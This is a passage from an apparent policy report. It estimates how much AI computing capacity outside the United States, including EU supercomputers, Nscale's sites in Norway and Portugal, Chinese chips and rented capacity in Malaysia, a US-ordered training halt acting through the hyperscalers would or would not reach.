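A Stanford study described by CIO Dive concluded that sovereign products from large American companies can give a country more control over parts of its AI systems while keeping it dependent in the long run. This fits S3NS well, since a halt meant to last a week would fail there, but a two-year halt that also cut off updates and new chips could do serious damage.

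### Public supercomputers and gigafactories

No American company operates the EU's public supercomputers. Public research centers run them, and EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, European governments and private partners, owns them alone or with the host institutions. The most powerful, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 in peak 8-bit performance. An order to the hyperscalers would not affect it. Nvidia could withhold software updates and replacement parts, but the research center already has the chips and knows how to run them.

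JUPITER has about 0.1 percent of the world's AI capacity and about an eighth as much computing power as the hypothetical Norwegian site. EuroHPC's other large systems, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, have older or fewer chips. Even if those systems doubled EuroHPC's total, it would have only 0.25 percent of world capacity. Scientists in many fields share EuroHPC's machines, so a long AI training run would displace other work.

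The planned AI gigafactories would be much larger. The European Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Five sites using Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have roughly 1.25 million H100-equivalents, more than all of Europe had at the end of 2025 if Europe held 5 percent of the world's capacity.

None of the European Commission's planned AI gigafactories exists yet, so they add nothing to current capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in June 2025 and was still preparing its formal call for proposals that December. It then delayed the call, and no construction had begun by June 2026.

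The ownership of the gigafactories is also undecided. The Commission wants public and private money, and a winning group could include an American cloud company as an investor, operator or tenant. The halt would not apply to a gigafactory run by the same kind of public center as JUPITER, but it could apply to one where a hyperscaler ran the cloud service, even though European taxpayers had helped to buy the machine.

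### The MGX campus in France

The largest project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, announced in May 2025 by the French AI developer Mistral, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment fund whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also controls G42. The partners planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the campus in 2028, so it adds no capacity today.

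At full size, the campus would have more than two-thirds as much power as *Europe 2031* forecasts for all of Europe at the end of 2026. It could hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it matched OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing capacity to power, and probably more with newer chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues nevertheless expect that France's gigawatt-scale plans will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

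None of the four partners is a hyperscaler, and the only American one, Nvidia, is a chip supplier. If Mistral or another European company operated the campus, a hyperscaler-based halt would probably not cover it. But the partners have not announced who will own the chips, and an American cloud company could rent part of the site. A halt would then cover that part until the owner found another tenant.

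The US government might have some influence through Abu Dhabi, because MGX and G42 both depend on good relations with American technology companies and officials. But the campus would be in France, with a French state bank among its backers. If France opposed a halt, US pressure on MGX might delay new investment but probably could not stop a training run.

### The EU's sovereignty package

The European Commission published a technological sovereignty package in June 2026. Its main measure for data centers, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud services for sensitive government work into four tiers. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that no American provider could legally meet the act's standards, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data a provider stores abroad. The lowest tier presumably has looser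 requirements than the highest, so the exclusion may apply only to the more sensitive work. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

It could change who builds the next sites, because governments would have to take their most sensitive work to companies under European control, though it would not force the hyperscalers to sell anything. S3NS would have an advantage over Amazon's sovereign cloud, and the hyperscalers would have a reason to license their software to European operators rather than run it themselves. At each site that passed to a European operator in this way, Washington could only weaken the capacity over time rather than stop it quickly.

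The effect of the tiers will depend on how they weigh ownership. Strubel warned the French inquiry that an existing EU scoring system counts ownership as only one of many criteria, so a cloud can score well and still be fully exposed to American law. He argued that protection from foreign law has to be a yes-or-no test. If the final act lets strong encryption or local staff make up for American ownership, Amazon's German subsidiaries might qualify and little would change.

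Even a strict version would probably affect only a small part of Europe's AI capacity, because sensitive government work needs far fewer chips than training models or serving millions of consumers. The package would also let the Commission override chipmakers' contracts in an emergency, but the Commission would have little power to enforce such an order on TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

The EU's plan to expand data centers may have a larger effect, possibly in the opposite direction. In 2025 the EU announced that it would at least triple its total data center capacity within five to seven years, a target based on where data centers are located, regardless of who owns them. American hyperscalers have the money and customers to build much of the new capacity, so the EU could meet its target while American companies control most of what is added.

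## Neocloud data centers rented by American companies

Hyperscalers also rent capacity in Europe from neoclouds. Microsoft has agreed to rent tens of thousands of chips in Norway and Portugal from Nscale, a British company. Because Microsoft would not own those chips, a halt would stop its work on them, but others might still use them.

### How the business works

A neocloud typically signs a large customer first, then borrows against the customer's promise to pay, buys chips with the loan, and repays it from the rent. Converge Digest's *Nebius Inks $17.4B Deal with Microsoft for AI Infrastructure* describes this arrangement at Nebius, a Dutch-registered neocloud, which planned to pay for the chips Microsoft would use with cash from the contract and debt secured against it. The customer may supply much of the money itself. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius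 AI Deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to pay nearly $7 billion in advance, about 40 percent of the contract's value.

Nscale borrows separately for chips and buildings. In February 2026 it arranged a $1.4 billion loan backed by its GPUs, which the law firm Milbank (2026) says would buy equipment for several customer contracts. The clusters for those contracts are in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain. In May, Nscale (2026) announced that five lenders had committed another $790 million to its data center in Narvik, in northern Norway. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) puts the project at 108 megawatts. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, a project that size would cost about $3.2 billion including chips, so the $790 million probably pays mostly for the building and its power equipment.

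The neocloud therefore owns the chips, but its lenders can claim them if it defaults, and only its customer may use them. Epoch AI's figure of 71 percent for the hyperscalers excludes such chips.

### Nscale's sites in Norway, Britain and Portugal

| Site | Announced size | Tenant | Contract | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW; about 52,000 GB300 chips, then over 30,000 Rubin chips | Microsoft | Five years and $6.2 billion for the GB300s | Under development in August 2026 |
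| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW | Not named | Not announced | 6.4 MW running in October 2026 |
| Loughton, Britain | 50 MW; about 23,000 GB300 chips | None, after Microsoft reportedly withdrew | Reportedly abandoned | No grid power expected until the 2030s |
| Sines, Portugal | About 20 MW and 12,600 GB300 chips, then over 66,000 Rubin chips | Microsoft | Several years | First chips probably running at least in part |

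Nscale owns or will own the chips at all four sites. Rubin is the Nvidia generation after the GB300.

The Narvik data center has changed tenants before opening. Nscale, OpenAI and the Norwegian investor Aker announced it in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, and OpenAI was to take about half the capacity. Microsoft signed a five-year contract there that September, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI and Nscale never reached a final agreement, and in April 2026 Microsoft took the capacity meant for OpenAI. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI will rent that capacity from Microsoft under an existing commitment to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

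The change means that a halt order to the hyperscalers would affect more of Narvik, because it would cover the work OpenAI does there through Microsoft. The order would not have affected that work if OpenAI had rented directly from Nscale.

Announced capacity is a poor guide to operating capacity. SiliconANGLE described Glomfjord in September 2025 as a 30-megawatt data center that Nscale was already operating. More than a year later, only 6.4 megawatts were running, and the project was about six months late. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) attributes the delay to construction problems, restrictions by local authorities, a transformer fire and cooling system leaks.

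The electricity grid is the obstacle at Loughton. The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out but gave no reasons, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

The project in Portugal seems to be going better. Nscale (2025) planned to start supplying the first 12,600 chips at Sines in early 2026, and by May the company was describing the next stage as building on that deployment. Nscale (2026) is putting €465 million into this much larger stage, a second building of 200 megawatts where the Rubin chips should start arriving in late 2027.

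Nscale's share prospectus gives the best total, listing five working data centers totaling 55 megawatts and 12 more sites in development. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in Nscale's contracts were active on August 31, 2026, so most of Narvik's first 52,000 chips cannot have been running by that date. If all 25,000 were GB300s, they would equal about 63,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of the capacity outside the United States and China at the end of 2025.

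### Nebius and the contract in New Jersey

Nebius is based in Amsterdam, but its best-known contract doesn't add to capacity outside the United States. In September 2025, an American subsidiary of the company agreed to supply Microsoft from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The contract has a five-year term and is worth about $17.4 billion through 2031 (Nebius, 2025). The site could grow to 300 megawatts. During a halt, American officials could go to the building with a court order, which they could not do in Narvik, Norway.

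The European sites matter more here, but much less information about them is public. Converge Digest mentions Nvidia clusters in a Paris building run by Equinix and planned capacity in Britain and Iceland, but doesn't give the sites' power capacity or name their tenants. Equinix is American, but as the Paris cluster's landlord it could do little except cut the power. Nebius also has a contract with Meta, but only the capacity Nebius supplies from outside the United States counts as foreign capacity.

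If Nvidia counts Nebius among its "sovereign AI" customers, Vineland also affects the earlier estimate of what hyperscalers own abroad, because some of the "sovereign" chips would then be in New Jersey. At its full 300 megawatts, the site would hold roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. That would raise the upper estimate by up to about one percentage point of world capacity, though Nebius had installed only part of the site by then.

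### A halt at Narvik

The Narvik site resembles the hypothetical Norwegian one but involves more companies. Nscale owns the chips, Microsoft rents them, and OpenAI will use some of them through Microsoft. A joint venture between Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft manages the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

An American order would go to Microsoft, which could end its own jobs and OpenAI's and close its other customers' accounts within hours, without help from anyone in Norway. That would stop the training run, at least at that site.

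Microsoft could do little more, because Nscale would still have the machines. SiliconANGLE reports that Nscale offers "bare-metal" clusters, which come without management software so that customers can install their own. If Microsoft rents on those terms, Nscale could wipe the machines and prepare them for another customer as part of its ordinary business. This would probably take weeks, and it would be far easier than restarting Amazon's cloud in Brandenburg against Amazon's wishes, because Nscale would not have to keep a hyperscaler's software running.

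Nscale has already replaced a tenant at Narvik, and ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Google would rent British capacity that OpenAI had given up. But both replacements were hyperscalers, and Nscale found them during a boom, for capacity it had mostly not built. A halt would rule out all five hyperscalers. The remaining candidates would include European developers such as Mistral, governments, and perhaps Chinese companies if export rules allowed it.

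American AI developers that rent directly from neoclouds could also take over this capacity. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion on Nscale's computing power over six years. An order addressed only to the hyperscalers would not stop Anthropic from using Nscale's machines, and Anthropic might want to take over Microsoft's share. The US government could close this gap with a separate order to Anthropic, but it has no such authority over Mistral.

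Nscale would also have strong reasons to wait. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of the value of its contracts, it is developing sites in Texas and West Virginia, and it plans to list its shares in New York. It also depends on Nvidia for chips and investment. The US government could make business very difficult for Nscale, even though its parent company is British and not an American national. If the halt lasted a few weeks, Nscale would probably leave the chips idle to protect those relationships, but after a year without rent it might not be able to afford to keep them idle.

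### What the contracts settle

The length of such a halt may therefore depend on the rent. The Energy Mag reports that Microsoft must pay Nebius whether or not it uses the chips, and the contract covers "dedicated" capacity. Ending every job at Vineland would not by itself free the machines for another customer. If Microsoft's Narvik contract works the same way, Microsoft could keep that site idle by continuing to pay.

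That would be expensive but affordable. The $6.2 billion contract comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or $24,000 for each of the 52,000 chips. If the US government wanted the halt to work, it could tell Microsoft to keep the lease and might offer to cover the cost. Simply ordering Microsoft to leave would be worse, because Nscale would have debts to pay and chips free to rent.

The companies' announcements give prices, durations and chip counts, but they leave the terms that matter most in a halt unsettled:

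- Whether an American government order would let Microsoft cancel or suspend its payments. Many commercial contracts excuse a party when the law prevents it from performing, but a ban on running AI jobs would not obviously prevent anyone from paying rent.
- Whether the owner may rent out idle chips while the original tenant is still paying.
- How soon the owner may find another tenant if the payments stop.

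Late delivery can presumably trigger penalties, since ServerNews reports that Nscale owed none for the delay at Glomfjord because it had warned the customer early. Microsoft's reported exit from Loughton suggests that a tenant can sometimes leave before a site opens, though Microsoft may have negotiated its way out rather than used a contractual right. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO* reported that Microsoft had also declined an option to rent more capacity in Texas. Announced totals that include such options overstate the capacity tenants have to pay for.

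If Nscale defaulted, its lenders would have some say over what happened to the chips and the building. Funds managed by the American firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the loan secured on its GPUs, so the US government could give them orders too. The lenders for the Narvik building are European and include Eksfin, Norway's state export credit agency. An American lender might obey an order to leave the chips switched off, but it would lose money every month because chips fall in value quickly as better ones appear.

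### CoreWeave abroad

CoreWeave is in the same business but is an American company. It runs data centers in Britain and has announced others in Norway, Sweden and Spain. An order to all American companies would cover these sites, and it would probably work about as well as an order to Amazon, because CoreWeave owns the chips and runs the cloud service on them. The sites belong only to the broadest of the three sets of American capacity.

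An order to the five hyperscalers alone would not cover CoreWeave's British sites. If Microsoft or Meta rented chips at one of them, it would have to stop its own jobs, but CoreWeave could then look for another customer, just as Nscale could. The US government could fix this by adding CoreWeave to the order. Adding Nscale would accomplish much less, because the order would have clear legal force only over its American subsidiaries.

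CoreWeave's foreign capacity is probably small. The company had 850 megawatts in total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI does not break down its estimate by country. If a tenth of the total were abroad, which is only an assumption, that would be 85 megawatts, or about 77,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 2 percent of the capacity outside the United States and China.

### How much foreign capacity neoclouds hold

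No published count separates neoclouds' foreign sites from their American ones, but the available figures are enough to estimate a rough range. The range includes CoreWeave's sites abroad and excludes state-backed companies such as G42.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents abroad, end of 2025 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Share of world AI capacity | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Share of all foreign capacity | 4% | 7% | 14% |
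| Share of capacity outside the United States and China | 6% | 11% | 22% |

The low figure comes from adding up capacity at individual sites. Nscale has 55 megawatts running, and the Australian neocloud Firmus has 43. Adding 85 for CoreWeave brings the total to about 180 megawatts, or roughly 165,000 H100-equivalents. This excludes Nebius and dozens of smaller companies. Some of the capacity opened only in 2026, so the total slightly overstates what these three companies had at the end of 2025.

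The high figure is based on the earlier limit of about 4 percent of world capacity for the 15 largest American and European neoclouds after CoreWeave. Including neoclouds in Asia would raise the foreign total, while excluding the 15 companies' American sites would lower it. The middle figure is a judgment and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A halt might or might not cover much of this capacity. If hyperscalers rent half of the middle estimate, they can stop work on 1 percent of the world's capacity in addition to what they own abroad, but only while the owners leave the chips idle.

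Neoclouds are growing quickly from this small base. CNA's *Nscale expects 14-fold revenue surge in amended IPO filing* reports that Nscale's revenue was $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, up from $21.3 million a year earlier, and that more than half of it came in the third quarter. Contracts have grown faster than working sites. The number of Nscale chips active or under contract rose from nearly 289,000 in August, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, to 461,000 in the prospectus, while the number running stayed at about 25,000.

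Nscale plans to install about 160,000 chips for Microsoft at Narvik and Sines. Doing so over roughly two years would multiply its current number of chips by more than six, or by about 2.5 each year. *Europe 2031* estimates that world capacity is growing slightly more slowly, by 2.2 times a year, and the newer chips are more powerful. Delays like those at Glomfjord would slow Nscale's growth. Across all neoclouds, capacity outside the United States may double or triple each year, which would keep their share of the world total about level or raise it modestly.

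That growth depends on investors, who have become more cautious. In October 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell 25 percent in a week and Firmus abandoned its stock market listing. By November, Nscale, which lost $1.7 billion in the first nine months of the year, was considering delaying its own listing. If neoclouds could no longer borrow cheaply, hyperscalers might build the foreign sites themselves or buy the unfinished ones. A halt would then cover more of the capacity abroad.

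## Chinese-owned capacity in China and rented capacity in Malaysia

The largest block of computing capacity that no American company owns is in China. It makes up about a tenth of the world total, or a little over a third of the capacity outside the United States. A halt that relied on hyperscalers would leave nearly all of it running. Chinese companies also rent American-designed chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. Whether a halt would stop that work depends on who owns and runs the machines.

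### Where China's chips came from

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 1.2 million came from legal imports or Chinese production. Smugglers brought in the other 660,000, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents through 2025 | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
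| Nvidia H20s, imported legally | 220,000 | 12% |
| Huawei chips made in 2025 | up to 640,000 | up to 34% |
| Other legal imports and Chinese-made chips | at least 340,000 | at least 18% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 35% |

The first and last rows are Epoch AI's estimates, and the middle two are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Its figures for 2026 imply that the best of these, the 910C, is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so Huawei's 2025 output was at most 640,000 H100-equivalents. The third row is the rest of the 1.2 million, presumably earlier Ascends, chips from smaller Chinese designers, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the United States tightened its export controls.

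Because the amount of smuggling is uncertain, estimates of China's share of the world's AI capacity range from about 7 percent to 14 percent. At the high end, more than half of China's chips would be smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing or been diverted. These come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could later find at the company's sites. Epoch AI discounted the total for errors in the allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and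 got a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the quantity each was likely to sell, and got about 700,000.

The detection rate matters most on the supply side, but there is little direct evidence for it. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggling. Its result is close to a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000, but the two are not independent because both draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

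### Why China looks bigger in gigawatts

Europe 2031 puts China's share of world capacity at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents and 11.5 percent in gigawatts. Both figures are based on Epoch AI's ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips. If both are right, a megawatt of Chinese-owned capacity delivers only about 40 percent as much computing power as a megawatt elsewhere.

Huawei's chips explain much of this gap, because they do less computing with the same electricity. The H20s probably widen it, because Nvidia cut their speed far more than their power use to comply with export controls. Smuggled chips are much more efficient, since many are recent Nvidia models. Counting them would add about three percentage points to China's share in H100-equivalents and roughly two to its share in gigawatts.

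Adding a Chinese share in gigawatts to an American share in H100-equivalents gives China about twice its proper weight. The gigawatt figure still shows that China has the power and buildings for far more computing than its chips can do. If Chinese companies could fill the same data centers with current Nvidia chips, their computing capacity would more than double.

### One Huawei site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, all owned by Huawei, and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The hypothetical Norwegian site has slightly more power and more than twice the computing capacity.

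The gap in cost per H100-equivalent is wider. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capital cost so far at $6.4 billion. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would cost about $6 billion at that project's price and hold around 250,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Horinger.

Epoch AI calculates that Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so all the chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, had less than twice as much computing capacity as that one site.

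Horinger's size is an estimate, since Huawei does not publish the number of chips there. Epoch AI combined company disclosures and reports about how full the racks were with satellite images, which it checked for signs that buildings were in use, such as spinning fans on the cooling towers. One building appeared to be running in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third in August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth by the end of 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts. The site would then have about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

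Horinger is well below frontier scale, but if American companies stopped training for years and Chinese companies did not, Chinese developers would have time to expand the site and catch up.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's sales to China

How fast Chinese capacity can grow depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how many Nvidia can sell in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

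The main obstacle to Chinese AI chip production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei has relied on smuggled memory and on Samsung memory it stockpiled before the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

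Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap is probably larger in practice than in these figures, though Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips into one system. Nvidia is also growing fast, so Huawei could add hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year to China's stock and still fall further behind.

Legal imports could change China's position faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials now consider each application separately. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security, according to the Federal Register. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that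 three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit performance as an H100, so three million of them would add more than one and a half times China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

Sales on that scale have not happened. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China in the three months ending in October. If these gave as much computing power per dollar as the H20s, they would add up to only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had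 agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

### Who owns the machines in Malaysia

Chinese companies can get around the chip shortage at home by renting chips abroad. Malaysia is one of the main places they can do this, and most of its large data centers are in Johor, the state next to Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as the United States tightened its controls on China. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

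Epoch AI's datasets don't show how many of Johor's chips each owner has, but other evidence identifies two kinds of owner in the region: American hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies based there.

According to Tan, the hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. At Stargate UAE's price per megawatt, that would pay for about 700 megawatts. Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity under contracts lasting five to seven years. A halt would cover the hyperscalers' capacity whoever rented it. Oracle, for instance, reportedly rents AI capacity outside China to Chinese customers, and it could close their accounts as easily as anyone else's.

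Megaspeed is the best-documented regional owner because investigators have been looking for its missing chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. If the counted chips were the same mix of models as the missing ones, they would equal about 190,000 H100s, more than twice Horinger's capacity and about 5 percent of all capacity outside the United States and China. If they were all older models, the total could be less than half that. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sells Chinese companies remote access to its American chips.

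If those suspicions are right, a single building in Malaysia houses American-designed chips that a Singaporean owner rents to Chinese customers. No hyperscaler has a known role there, so an order to the five hyperscalers would have no effect, even though every important chip came from an American company. To stop the work quickly, the US government would need cooperation from Malaysia, which could cut the power, or Singapore, which could put pressure on the owner.

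The table compares this arrangement with others that could exist on the same street in Johor.

| Owner and operator | Tenant | Effect of a halt order to the hyperscalers | American export rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler | Chinese company | Stops the work | License needed above a set amount of computing power |
| Singaporean or Malaysian company | Chinese company | None | The same license, but harder to enforce |
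| Singaporean or Malaysian company | American hyperscaler | Stops the hyperscaler's jobs, but the owner could find another tenant | No license needed for this use |
| Chinese company | Any | None | License needed for the owner to acquire the chips at all |

Similar deals exist elsewhere in Asia. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese cloud company. The Tencent deal covers roughly 37,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half the capacity of Horinger. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports an American government allegation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also used Nvidia chips in Asian data centers.

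### What American law says about renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company generally could not buy advanced American chips but apparently could rent them. In 2023, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data center was. The rule did not explicitly mention computing power sold as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules. As late as May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal".

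That description may no longer be accurate, because the Commerce Department's remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million points of processing performance. This is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips on the scale that the AI Diffusion Rule used. INF Tech's rental would be more than seven times that threshold.

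Several provisions make the rule difficult to avoid by rearranging the chips:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- Renting through an intermediary counts as renting to the Chinese company behind it.
- Chips already installed can come under the rule if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.
- Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

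National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers. If a data center will not identify its customers, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

The rule allows some Chinese use. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, as long as somebody reports the use to the government. This exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems. The rule probably doesn't cover chips in the United States either, because it controls exports and later transfers of hardware, and Tan explains that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export.

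The department's power to do this is disputed. It now says the 2023 rule always covered rentals, which would make years of business in Southeast Asia retroactively illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about past deployments "contestable". WilmerHale notes that the department had supported a new law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. A data center company that lost its Chinese customers could cite that support in court against the department.

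The Remote Access Security Act is still a bill. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that it had not cleared the Senate by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, so Congress may legislate on the issue through the defense bill without passing the Remote Access Security Act.

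The House text of the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access where it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but would not itself ban any rentals. The text covers use by any "foreign person", not only by Chinese companies. In principle, Washington could then require licenses for work on American chips at sites that no hyperscaler owns, such as Nscale's in Norway or G42's in Abu Dhabi, and so extend a halt well beyond the hyperscalers. But the owners would still control the machines, and Washington could only threaten penalties and refuse to supply more chips.

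Nvidia has set a much looser limit. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that the company will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A cloud company with 86,000 chips could stay within that limit while renting 43,000 to Chinese customers, over a hundred times the number that triggers the government's rule. Eastland reports that in late November or early December, Nvidia also told neoclouds outside the United States that they would have to use software that tracks where their chips are. This would help find smuggled chips, but a chip's location does not show who is renting it.

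### Does renting keep China dependent?

Some opponents of these controls want to preserve American power over Chinese AI. As Tan explains their reasoning, while Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off in a crisis, but it can carry out that threat only once. Carrying it out early would encourage Beijing to replace American technology sooner and might provoke retaliation like China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports. American intelligence agencies can also legally collect information about foreign customers from American cloud companies, so Chinese developers that rent from them may be easier to watch.

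Supporters of controls reply that it makes little sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting out its computing power. They also argue that unlimited renting reduces leverage, because an offer to license slightly worse chips is worth little in negotiations if Chinese companies can already rent the best ones.

The disagreement depends heavily on how quickly China could replace the chips it rents, and the production figures favor the supporters for the next few years. Beijing is already pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a shortage of memory, rather than a lack of customers, is holding Huawei back. Losing access to rented chips would give China another reason to build its own, but would not by itself fix the memory shortage. The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Tan warns that strict customer checks could push data center owners toward Chinese suppliers, although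 those suppliers currently have few AI chips to spare for export.

For a halt, who rents out the machines matters more than either side's general argument. An American order could reach a Chinese developer's work if it trains on Oracle's machines in Malaysia, but not if it trains on Megaspeed's. If the developer moved back to Horinger, its work would be even further out of reach. The November rule applies the same threshold to Oracle and Megaspeed, so it could drive Chinese work away from the sites where Washington has the most control.

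The rule's license requirement for chips bound for Malaysia, however, exempts buyers based in the United States. Microsoft or Oracle should therefore find it easier than a Singaporean neocloud to build new capacity in Johor, and owners who lose their Chinese tenants may try to replace them with hyperscalers. Over a few years, this could raise the share of Malaysian capacity that a halt would cover, unless President Trump's threatened tax on building abroad keeps American companies away.

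### Chinese cloud companies abroad

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also run their own cloud regions outside China. In the Oxford group's second census, at least 17 of the 39 Chinese-run regions with AI chips must have been outside China, compared with at least 61 American-run regions outside the United States.

These regions are probably small, since Richardson and colleagues found almost no investment in AI projects run by Chinese operators outside China. The 5 percent of world capacity that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese owners already includes the chips in these regions, so adding them would count them twice.

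A halt ordered through the American hyperscalers would not affect Chinese cloud providers, so a customer who lost an Amazon account could try to move to Alibaba. American export rules limit the capacity available there. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 31, 2026, in which BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate. Without a license, Alibaba's overseas regions have to rely on older Nvidia chips, machines rented from others, or the few chips that Chinese manufacturers can spare.

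## How much capacity would stay outside a halt, now and in 2031

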